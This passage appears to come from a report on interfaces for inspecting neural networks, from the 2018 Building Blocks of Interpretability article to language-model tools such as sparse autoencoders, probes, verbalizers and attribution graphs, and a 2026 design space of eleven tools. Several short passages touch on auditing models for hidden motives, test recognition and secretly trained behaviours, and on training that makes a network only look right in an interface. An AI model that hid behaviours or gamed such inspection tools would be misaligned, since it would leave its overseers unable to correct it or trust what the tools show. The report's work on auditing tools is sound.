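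The article's spatial interface works on hidden layers instead. It calculates the attribution of each position to all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into a colour, which it lays over the activation grid. When the user moves the cursor to a position, the interface lists the classes that position supports most and highlights related positions in other hidden layers, so the user can follow the evidence through the network. Researchers had mostly run attribution between the input and the output. The article presents this layer-to-layer version as a case where thinking about the interface led to a more general technique.

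The channel interface rearranges the same evidence by detector. It shows pictures of the channels that contributed most to the answer. Hovering over a channel shows a heatmap of where it was active, and clicking on it shows the channels in earlier layers that fed it and the channels in later layers that it supported.

A small invented example shows what each interface leaves out. Suppose a photograph has two positions and a layer has two detectors, and these are the attributions to "Labrador retriever":

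| | Floppy-ear detector | Pointed-ear detector | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog's head** | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Cat's head** | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| **Total for the detector** | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The spatial interface displays the right-hand column and the channel interface displays the bottom row. If the four inner numbers were instead 0.7 and 0.8 for the dog and 0.9 and −1.6 for the cat, all the totals would stay the same, but the network would get most of its floppy-ear evidence from the cat. Even both sets of totals together would not reveal this fault. In a real layer, the user could find it by checking individual neurons, but Olah and colleagues estimate that it would take hours just to go through the many channels that slightly affect an answer.

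### Groups of neurons

Many neurons are active together, and many others are barely active. This suggests that a few well-chosen groups could represent the 100,000 neurons. The article uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to find these groups. NMF approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones.

The first step is to flatten the cube into a table V with one row for each of the 196 positions and one column for each of the 528 channels. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), which uses the same step, points out that the order of the rows has no effect on the result, so the method ignores which positions are neighbours. For six groups, NMF then looks for a table S with 196 rows and 6 columns and a table P with 6 rows and 528 columns, such that

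V ≈ S × P, with no negative numbers in S or P.

Each row of P gives the amount of each channel in one group. Each column of S gives the strength of one group at every position. The program adjusts both tables to minimize the total squared error.

Here is an invented layer with four positions and four channels. The last two columns give the strengths of two groups. Group A is two parts floppy ear to one part dog snout, and group B is equal parts pointed ear and whiskers.

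| Position | Floppy ear | Dog snout | Pointed ear | Whiskers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the dog's face | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Edge of the dog's face | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's face | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Where the two animals touch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is A plus B. In this example the factorization is exact and saves no space. At mixed4d, storing six groups takes 6 × 196 + 6 × 528 = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, about 4% as many, so the approximation loses some information.

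Groups can have pictures and attributions like any other atom. With six groups, the photograph of the puppy and the kitten has the following attributions at mixed4d. The groups run left to right across the photograph, and the last column is the first score minus the second.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.1 |
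| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.7 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.9 |

Six rows are few enough to read. Group 3 counts against both animals but more heavily against the cat, so to someone asking why the network preferred one answer to the other, it is evidence for the dog.

The ban on negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose neurons replace any negative value with zero. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, reproduces the table more accurately with the same number of groups, but it allows negative numbers, so one of its groups might amount to "dog features minus cat features". Olah and colleagues chose NMF because, in their experience, its groups seemed more independent and meaningful, though they didn't test this.

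Somebody else did. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared NMF, PCA and clustering, which assigns each position to a single group. The 157 people who completed the study each saw groups from one method only. They looked at an image with one area highlighted and chose which of five groups it matched, with sample images to show what each group contained. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower than that. These were the average scores:

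| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, general photographs | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, general photographs | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA every time, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only in the middle row. More worryingly, with ResNet50 and general photographs, people who used PCA groups were right about half as often as people who used NMF groups, yet were about as confident (78.3% versus 77.7%). A designer could not have learned which grouping to use by asking users whether they understood the display.

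Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each method could reproduce the network's own predictions. PCA did best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. The most faithful grouping was therefore also the hardest to read, so a designer has to trade faithfulness against readability. The study is a direct test of the choice of atom, because only the grouping changed between displays. It doesn't show that better groups help people catch a network's mistakes, since matching a highlighted area to a group is a different task.

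Later work has treated the choice of method as a single dimension. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recasts PCA, NMF and clustering as versions of dictionary learning, so that researchers can compare them on the same measures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that NMF and clustering give stable groups while PCA's are highly unstable, which is a further reason to distrust a display that uses PCA.

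Each set of 2018 groups also fits only one photograph. The next photograph gets a new set, so it's hard for users to learn what the groups mean or notice a pattern across cases. *CRAFT* (2022) avoids this by computing a bank of groups once, from pieces of many images, and then computing only the groups' strengths for each new image. The features that sparse autoencoders now extract from language models are reusable in the same way.

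Groups in different layers may also not correspond to each other. If one layer has a group for the dog's head, a user would like the previous layer to have groups for the parts of that head. The article's method splits each activation among the later groups in proportion to its attribution to each, then factorizes the enlarged table. This separates, for example, a fur detector's activity on the dog from its activity on the cat. Olah and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best method and expect someone to improve on it.

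### The goal decides what to factorize

NMF can factorize any table without negative numbers, so the designer has to choose which table to use. According to the article, the choice depends on the purpose of the interface. Factorizing the activations shows what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients, the rates at which the output responds to each neuron, shows what would change the network's behaviour. Factorizing the attributions shows what caused its present behaviour.

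Take the grass and floppy-ear detectors from the earlier example of attribution and add one for dog collars:

| Detector | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dog collar | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Groups made from the activations would give most weight to the grass, which had no effect on the answer. Groups made from the gradients would emphasise the collar, which isn't in the photograph but would raise the score if it were. Only groups made from the attributions would emphasise the ear. An auditor who wants to know why a screener rejected an applicant needs attributions, while an applicant who wants to know what to change would do better with gradients. A designer can also compromise between the three.

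*Understanding RL Vision* compares applying NMF to a network's activations with applying it to attributions. The researchers trained the network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They computed the attributions for the network's estimate of its chance of success. With only a few groups, applying NMF to attributions usually picked out more important features. In one example, the four groups respond to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or an enemy moving right. Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them in one table.

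Attribution also requires choosing a target, and a network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible targets. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), which factorizes the contributions of neurons, uses a single target to avoid an unmanageable three-dimensional array of inputs, neurons and outputs. Activations don't require a target, so they are the easier choice for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

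### The grammar

Olah and colleagues describe all these displays in one vocabulary. An interface is a union of elements. Each element has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, either feature visualization or ordinary graphics such as heatmaps. The content belongs to a substrate, which consists of the layers on display and the atoms into which those layers are divided. Operations can transform the content, for example by filtering it or projecting it onto another substrate.

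The interfaces above come apart like this:

| Interface | Content | Presentation | Atoms | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | activations | pictures of detectors | neurons | sort by strength |
| Activation grid | activations | pictures of mixtures | positions | scale by strength |
| Spatial attribution | attributions | colours over the grid | positions | compress 1,000 classes, link layers |
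| Channel attribution | attributions | pictures and links | channels | keep the strongest |
| Neuron groups | activations | pictures and coloured areas | groups | factorize |

The article's opening figure combines several elements to help someone compare two possible answers for one photograph, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Its design takes three steps.

The interface first uses feature visualization to turn the 528 channels of mixed4d into pictures, so that a viewer can recognise what each channel responds to. Because there are so many, it then calculates each channel's attribution to the two classes and keeps only the few that matter to the comparison. Hovering over one of these channels projects its activations onto the spatial positions and displays them as a heatmap, which shows where the channel is active.

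The order of the steps shows how a goal can guide the composition. Each step adds what the previous one lacked or reduces what it left too much of, and the designer can consider which other parts would do the same job. For example, groups could replace the filter, since both reduce 528 items to a handful. Groups would keep some information from every detector, whereas the filter keeps a few detectors whole and discards the rest.

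Building the interface from separate parts also made it easier to adapt to CoinRun, where feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of colour at the layers of interest. After several fixes failed, *Understanding RL Vision* replaced the generated pictures with patches of real game frames that activated each group. It also replaced the simple attribution formula with integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of an activation as it rises from zero to its actual value. The layout stayed much the same, with coloured groups laid over the image and a legend of pictures to explain them.

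### Counting the combinations

The article doesn't say how many interfaces its grammar allows, but some illustrative arithmetic gives an idea. Take one layer and ignore operations. With four kinds of atom, two kinds of content (activations and attributions) and two styles of presentation (feature visualization and ordinary graphics), there are

4 × 2 × 2 = 16

possible elements. An interface can consist of one element, which gives 16 designs, or of two different ones, which gives 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. That makes 136 interfaces with one or two elements. Allowing a third adds 560 more, for a total of 696.

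The number of possible interfaces grows quickly with more layers. GoogLeNet has nine layers of the same type as mixed4d. If an element can sit on any of them, there are 144 possible elements and 10,440 possible interfaces with one or two elements.

Many of these designs would be poor. Attribution for individual neurons would fill the screen with 100,000 items, and some pairs of elements would be redundant. The article gives no rules for excluding such designs, whereas Vega-Lite's rules are precise enough for a computer to apply. The article says that a formal grammar could represent its design space, but that drawing the space was more helpful. The drawing shows the layers and atoms as a grid and the elements as points and connections on it. A reader can use it to think about alternatives, but a program couldn't generate them from it.

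### Adding a substrate

A new building block enlarges the design space because it can be combined with the existing ones. The article's main example is the network's training images. Koh and Liang showed in 2017 how to estimate the influence of each training example on a network's output. Olah and colleagues propose treating these examples as another substrate, which allows three kinds of interface. The first, Koh and Liang's original use, shows which training images did most to make the network output "Labrador retriever". The second shows which images did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire. The third shows which images led the network to treat floppy ears as evidence for a Labrador.

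The last two go beyond what Koh and Liang proposed, and the difference between them matters in practice. If a résumé screener penalises certain names, one set of training examples may have taught it to recognise those names, and another may have taught it to score them badly. Someone repairing the training data would want the second set. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) has since done something similar for language models by tracing the influence of training data through learned features, one of which responds to requests for abuse and humiliation.

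In the arithmetic above, a fifth kind of atom raises the number of elements from 16 to 20 and the number of interfaces with one or two elements from 136 to 210.

The article's other proposed substrate is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Including them in the design space allows interfaces that change a network as well as display it. Huang and colleagues later made this possibility a dimension of their own design space. Nearly all the article's techniques are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how to adjust the parameters to alter what the display shows. People could then object to a network's reasons as well as its answers. The article warns that such training might instead produce a network that only looks right in the interface.

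After finding a buzzsaw feature with their interface, the CoinRun researchers edited the network's weights by hand to remove it, then ran the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature was real. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed on 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network was therefore still avoiding many buzzsaws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them that the interface didn't show.

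### The prototypes came first

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents a handful of interfaces and explains why each should help, but reports no user study. It acknowledges doubts about the reliability of both feature visualization and attribution. It doesn't work through the possible combinations of building blocks and compare them. It describes its interfaces as a small part of what is possible, and the design space as a way to explore the rest systematically.

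The article's contribution notes describe how its interfaces were developed. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev made a number of demonstrations that combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. Chris Olah generalised these in early 2017 and added attribution. Katherine Ye prototyped early interfaces for spatial attribution, and Ian Johnson built the one for neuron groups. Arvind Satyanarayan, first author on *Vega-Lite*, made most of the final versions, and he and Olah turned the ideas behind the work into a grammar.

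So the main ideas for the displays began as ad hoc tools and the grammar generalised from them, just as Wilkinson programmed his charts one type at a time before he found their common parts. This means the Labrador interfaces can't count as designs discovered through systematic exploration. The two new displays of training examples are better candidates, because they came from putting a new substrate into an existing scheme, but in 2018 they were only sketches.

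## Which ways of inspecting language models have been tried, and which are missing?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens rather than an image, and works on a long list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds to it, and the final list yields a prediction of the next token. Anyone building an interface to this process still has to choose an atom, and there are more candidates now than in 2018. Huang and colleagues reviewed the candidates in November 2026 and then set out a design space of what people could do with them. The eleven existing tools in the paper's table leave most of the space's 240 cells empty.

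### Atoms for language models

Neurons are the atoms that come with the network. In a language model, the word usually means a unit in one of the blocks called MLPs, which alternate with blocks that move information between tokens. When a neuron fires, it adds

a × w

to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. An interface can therefore describe a neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds.

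For years most researchers thought neurons were poor units of analysis, because many seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has more concepts than neurons.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo the sharing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, or features, and rewrites a layer's activations x as a mixture of a few of them:

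x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength, which is usually zero. This resembles the factorization behind the neuron groups in the Labrador interface, but the dictionary is much larger and the same one serves for every input. Training minimizes

squared error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

so λ is the price of using features. Suppose one feature with a strength of 4 leaves a squared error of 3, and a second feature with a strength of 1 cuts the error to 1. With λ = 1, the totals are 7 for one feature and 6 for both, so the autoencoder uses both. With λ = 3, they are 15 and 16, and it drops the second. A higher price makes the display simpler and less faithful. A transcoder is a variant that predicts a block's output from its input, so its features stand for steps in a computation.

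A probe is a direction v in the space of activations, which researchers fit to labelled examples, such as true and false statements. Its reading for an activation x is the dot product x · v. If x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Researchers can also use v to steer the model. Adding 3v to x raises the reading to 5, and subtracting v from x lowers it to 1. Huang and colleagues cite work that found directions for refusal, truth, political beliefs and sycophancy. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

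A verbalizer is a second language model that receives the inspected model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are trained on pairs of questions and answers, while natural language autoencoders learn to write descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt. Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training. Auditors have used verbalizers to look for hidden motives and for signs that a model has recognised a test. Users can ask a verbalizer anything, but Huang and colleagues warn that it may make up answers, and that describing what a model "believes" or "wants" encourages people to see intentions in statistics. Instead of a verbalizer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a technique that identifies the concepts a model is poised to verbalize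 at a given point.

Each of these atoms describes one place in the network, whereas a circuit is a minimal set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. An attribution graph shows the connections for a particular prompt, with features as nodes and their estimated influence on each other as lines. Anthropic (2025) released Circuit Tracer, free software that makes these graphs for open models, and cautioned that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps. For the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", a graph might show a feature for plural subjects making "are" more likely, and perhaps another for "cabinet" making "is" more likely.

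Circuit Tracer's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes an interface in which a user can click on a node to select it, label it, pin it to a side panel, and group several nodes into a "supernode". For one small model, the user can also change the pinned nodes and see how the output changes. Grouping nodes by hand takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do it, and the resulting labels are useful even though the method ignores each feature's position in the network and the prompt. The method works with neurons as well as transcoder features, so a designer can use either as the interface's atom without changing the rest.

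### The renewed case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Part of the evidence comes from GoogLeNet, the network in the Labrador interfaces. The people who first studied it could make sense of almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but a single neuron covered many kinds of car where larger versions had several car neurons.

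Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Some neurons look confusing because their jobs have broadened. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one job or two is a matter of definition. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on such choices and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

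A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) got a similar result by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

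The semantic dictionary of 2018 illustrated each neuron with a picture of what excites it. A similar display for language models that showed only what excites each neuron would make the John neuron look meaningless.

Even if nearly every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialist blocks of a Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), counts the neurons that 23 models need to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The larger figure is almost three times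 the number of neurons in mixed4d, which already had too many for a person to read.

Attribution can reduce the number of neurons to inspect when the question is narrow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "the keys on the cabinet". The list would probably be longer for a broader question, such as why an agent chose one supplier over another.

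Tigges and colleagues also wrote descriptions of neurons that let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy, though, because the alternative passages were random text. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, those passages are easier to distinguish from random text than from passages about Utah.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. In detection, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. A designer who chooses neurons therefore avoids training a second model but loses some accuracy if the tool is for detection. Few existing tools use neurons this way.

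### Four dimensions and eleven tools

Huang and colleagues built their design space from methods. They went through surveys of research on model internals from 2024 to 2026, extracted every technique, and grouped the techniques into families. They kept a technique only if somebody had used it for more than explaining or describing a model. Then, following morphological analysis, they sorted what was left into four dimensions:

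| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| **Interaction** (what the user does) | inspect, steer, edit |
| **Target** (which internals) | activations, components, circuits, parameters |
| **Referent** (what the internals represent) | concept, computation, user information, behaviour |
| **Purpose** (why the user wants it) | mechanistic understanding, sensemaking, decision support, auditing, control |

Inspecting means reading a model without changing anything. Steering pushes the model by an adjustable amount, and editing makes a targeted change, such as removing a part. Components are the outputs of the network's building blocks. User information is what the model has inferred about the person using it. Sensemaking means learning about the world from the model, as chess players have learned new concepts from chess programs. Decision support means helping someone judge how much to rely on an answer.

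The design space has 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 cells, though the paper doesn't give this total. Huang and colleagues rule out one pair of values, steering and parameters, which removes 1 × 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 cells and leaves 220. They see a milder conflict between parameters and user information, because researchers usually measure what a model has inferred about someone by looking at its activations. Ruling out that pair as well would remove another ten cells.

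They then place eleven existing interfaces in the space. The last column below, added for this report, gives the number of cells each tool could occupy, found by multiplying the numbers of values in its row.

| Interface | Interaction | Target | Referent | Purpose | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN Dissect | inspect, edit | components | concept | mechanistic understanding, control | 4 |
| GAN Paint | inspect, edit | components | concept | control | 2 |
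| TalkTuner | inspect, steer | activations | user information | control, auditing | 4 |
| Neural Transparency | inspect | activations | behaviour | decision support | 1 |
| Multi-Turn Neural Transparency | inspect | activations | behaviour | decision support | 1 |
| Circuit Tracer | inspect, edit | circuits, components | computation, behaviour | mechanistic understanding | 8 |
| Assistant Axis | edit | activations | behaviour | control, auditing | 2 |
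| Goodfire Ember | inspect, steer | activations | concept, behaviour | control, auditing | 8 |
| ConceptViz | inspect, steer | activations | concept | sensemaking | 2 |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | inspect | activations | concept | sensemaking | 1 |
| Concept Explorer | inspect | activations | concept | sensemaking | 1 |

The column adds up to 34. Five of those repeat a cell that another tool already fills, so the eleven tools fill 29 distinct cells, or 13% of the 220.

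The count of 29 occupied cells is uncertain. TalkTuner shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it. Presumably showing the inferences serves auditing and changing them serves control, but counting every combination of values also credits TalkTuner with inspecting for control and steering for auditing. Pairing each tool's values as sparingly as possible lowers the total to 14. However, the table doesn't list steering for Circuit Tracer, although the tool's button for changing nodes is labeled "Steer". Adding it and counting every combination would raise the total to 33. Some occupied cells may also be out of date, since a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says the company has deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. If that includes Ember, it affects eight of the 29.

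On any of these counts the space is mostly empty, which isn't surprising when there are eleven tools and 220 cells. The pattern is more informative than the total. These are the filled cells by target and purpose:

| | Mechanistic understanding | Sensemaking | Decision support | Auditing | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations** (60 cells) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **Components** (60) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
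| **Circuits** (60) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Parameters** (40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every auditing tool in the table works on activations, and people have used circuits only to understand the model. Decision support, which the family with the aquarium passes needs, has one filled cell out of 44.

### Which empty cells are worth filling?

The cells that pair inspection with control probably shouldn't exist. Inspection doesn't change the model, and control means changing its behaviour, so a tool that only inspects can't provide control. A user could read the display and then reword the prompt, but the control would then come from the prompt. Excluding this pair would remove 16 cells, four of them filled. Three of these count as filled only because of the generous crossing. The fourth comes from GAN Paint, whose only listed purpose is control and which lets users edit as well as inspect.

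Auditing with circuits looks like an opportunity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards immediate safety work, including investigations of why models misbehaved. Such investigations often depend on finding out what led a model to a decision, and attribution graphs are used to answer that sort of question. The obstacle has been labour, because an auditor can't spend an afternoon grouping nodes for every suspicious prompt. Automatic annotation would help, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* includes a first attempt at searching for interesting graphs without specifying in advance what to look for.

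New circuit tools mostly let people inspect models in the ways Circuit Tracer already did. *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users cluster features and intervene on a whole cluster, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) has an editor for adding, removing and switching off nodes. Neither appears in the table, and adding them would probably fill few new cells. This is roughly what one would expect if people build tools as they need them, since those who build circuit tools are mostly researchers who want to understand circuits.

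The forty parameter cells also have uses. The CoinRun researchers edited weights by hand to check that their buzzsaw feature was real. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a retrained model with its counterpart in the original, and use the differences to find behaviours that somebody trained into the model and hid. Their method inspects parameters to audit behaviour, but it is not yet an interface, and the cell for such an interface is empty.

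Other cells are useful only to some people. Editing a circuit for decision support makes little sense for the aquarium family, who have no reason to disable parts of an agent's network before believing a price. But a recruiter who suspects that a screener marks people down for the name of their university might want to disable parts of its network to see whether the score changes.

### Tools for people who aren't experts

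Only three of the eleven tools serve lay users: TalkTuner and the two versions of Neural Transparency, which chart the personality traits a custom chatbot is likely to show. Huang and colleagues present this as a main finding, but it doesn't come from the grid, because whether users are lay or expert isn't one of its four dimensions. They discuss it separately, as a consideration that applies across all four. Adding it as a fifth dimension would give the space 440 cells, with lay tools filling five and expert tools 24.

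Leaving out the user also affects which new ideas count as new. The paper proposes three speculative applications, and its descriptions are specific enough to place them:

- A Shakespeare studio would let students see which literary devices a passage activates in a model and steer the model's own writing. It would use the same two cells as ConceptViz.
- Latent Mirror would let someone ask why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks, and trace this to a symptom they mentioned once. Five of its six cells are already full, and only editing user information is new.
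- Causal Auditor, the tool for checking a résumé screener, could occupy twelve cells, of which eleven are empty.

So only Causal Auditor is mainly a proposal to fill gaps in the grid. The other two are new in their users and subject matter, which the grid's dimensions don't cover.

Huang and colleagues cite research finding that lay users generally prefer signals of the model's confidence and context to an account of its internals, which would favor building tools for decision support. But their review also finds that earlier tools for explaining AI often did very little to reduce over-reliance or improve people's performance. Designs that make users stop and think have done better at reducing over-reliance, so a display of internals may need to include prompts that make users think.

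*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes an interface meant to give non-experts more to do. A reader can pick a token, follow it through the twelve layers of GPT-2 as its meaning shifts with context, and write notes along the way, much as medieval readers wrote in margins. The interface is an early prototype, and workshops are still to come. The project also includes a "swatchbook" of ways to draw the layers, such as grids, constellations and translucent overlays, on the grounds that the choice affects what people notice.

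Huang and colleagues suggest which displays suit which targets, such as graphs for circuits, but they don't make display a dimension of their grid. Three tools for exploring concepts therefore share a cell, regardless of how different they look on screen. Neural Transparency also shares a cell with its successor, even though the successor updates during the conversation. The displays for the aquarium task differed in form and timing, so this grid would not help a team choose between them.

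### Starting from tools instead of methods

*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) started from 51 existing systems. The researchers listed 21 that they knew, added 33 from surveys, and removed three that failed their criteria. They broke each system into a user interface (such as a slider, brush, or text prompt), a model object that the user controls (such as activations or weights), and a mapping from one to the other.

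The corpus shows what designers usually do. Most systems use text prompts or images as input, and most have a fixed mapping in which one control changes one thing. It also led to two proposals. The first recombines familiar parts by letting users paint directly on a model's internal feature maps, which existing tools change only indirectly through the prompt. The second is about sliders. GANSlider and SliderSpace control different model objects, but both use a rule of the form

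new value = old value + s × direction

where s is the position of the slider. Equal movements of the slider produce equal changes in the numbers, but often very unequal changes in the picture. The researchers propose a mapping that evens out the visible changes instead. The same problem could affect a slider that steers a chatbot, if moving it from 1 to 2 does nothing and moving it from 2 to 3 makes the chatbot rude. The mapping isn't a dimension for Huang and colleagues, perhaps because surveys of methods have little reason to discuss how a slider feels.

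A design space derived from existing tools can't include a value that no tool has used. If Huang's team had derived their dimensions from their eleven tools, parameters would not have been a target, and the space would have had 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 180 cells. It would have left out the opportunity to audit a model from its weights. The corpus also depends on the rules for including tools. The image researchers excluded tools that only analyse a model without changing what it generates, which would rule out most inspection tools.

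The two spaces differ on one combination, the steering of parameters. Huang and colleagues exclude it, which almost follows from their definition of steering as changing behaviour through representations. But SliderSpace uses a slider to adjust the weights of an image generator by a continuous amount. Unless language models differ from image generators in a way that matters here, the twenty cells that the consistency check removed include designs that people have already built for image generators.

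## Can inspection tools be assembled from reusable software parts?

Designers can compose descriptions of a tool, or programmers can compose working pieces of software. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* offers a grammar for composing descriptions. A designer can use it to specify an interface that pairs attributions with pictures of channels, but somebody still has to program that interface. With software components, a programmer connects a working chart to a working list of examples, and the two run together. Vega-Lite supports both kinds of composition, because every valid description in it is also a chart that a computer can draw. Many inspection tools have only a grammar or only components. Ideas are slow to try out without components, because somebody has to program each one first. When there are components but no grammar, programmers can connect them even if the result makes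 no sense.

### Symphony

*Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) describes an early component toolkit for machine learning from Apple. Before designing it, its designers interviewed nine Apple employees about the tools they used to examine data and models. One replied, "right now, we basically have no tools". Another inspected icons one by one in a file explorer. Some larger teams had built their own tools. Five of the nine said they avoided existing tools because these didn't run where they worked, such as in notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). One wouldn't immediately use anything that took longer than five to ten minutes.

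After design sessions with 31 people from ten teams, the researchers built eleven components. Each provides one kind of view, such as a list of examples, a set of likely duplicates, a map, or a table showing which classes the model confuses with each other.

Every component receives the same three inputs: a table with one row per example, an address for fetching the raw images or sounds, and a shared state that records which rows the user has filtered, grouped or selected. When a user selects ten suspicious pictures in one component, the state changes and the other components update to match. A developer can therefore write a component without knowing what else will be on the screen.

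Separate code, called a wrapper, connects the components to the place where people work. One wrapper runs them in a notebook and another exports them to a web page. Both use the same visualization code. An engineer can explore the data in a notebook, export the useful components, and send a manager a link that preserves the filters.

Three Apple teams then tried Symphony on their own data in hour-long sessions. The clearest finding came from a team with a large collection of icon screenshots. Their participant expected duplicates but thought the team's procedures prevented the same icon from appearing in both the training and test sets. The duplicates component showed many copies, and grouping them by set showed that a significant number appeared in both, so the team had been testing its model partly on images used to train it.

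Finding this fault took two components. The duplicates component alone would have shown copies that the participant already expected, and grouping alone would have shown two sets of icons. This is decent evidence that linked components can be more useful together than separately. But Bäuerle and colleagues didn't compare Symphony with another tool or with a short script that looks for duplicates, so the team might have found the problem another way.

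The researchers also chose the components for each team in advance. Eleven components allow 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 selections, without counting the ways to arrange them. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that Symphony doesn't guide users on which components suit a given task.

### One explanation leads to another

A grammar from two years earlier was about what to look at next. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, start from the observation that each explanation of a model raises further questions. They sort explanations along two dimensions. One is what to explain, which can be the data, the whole model or a single prediction. The other is how to explain it:

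- **Parts** show how much each variable contributed.
- **A profile** shows how the result changes as one variable changes.
- **A distribution** shows how common each value is.

Crossing the dimensions gives nine cells, and the grammar provides 17 existing methods that cover seven of them.

The methods are related mathematically. For a model f and a particular case x, the profile of variable j is

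g(z) = f(x with variable j changed to z)

and the profile for the whole model is the average of g(z) over all cases. An average can hide a lot. Suppose a model values two footballers, and changing their age from 25 to 35 lowers one from €40 million to €20 million and raises the other from €20 million to €40 million. The average profile stays at €30 million, which suggests that age doesn't matter, although it matters a great deal for both players.

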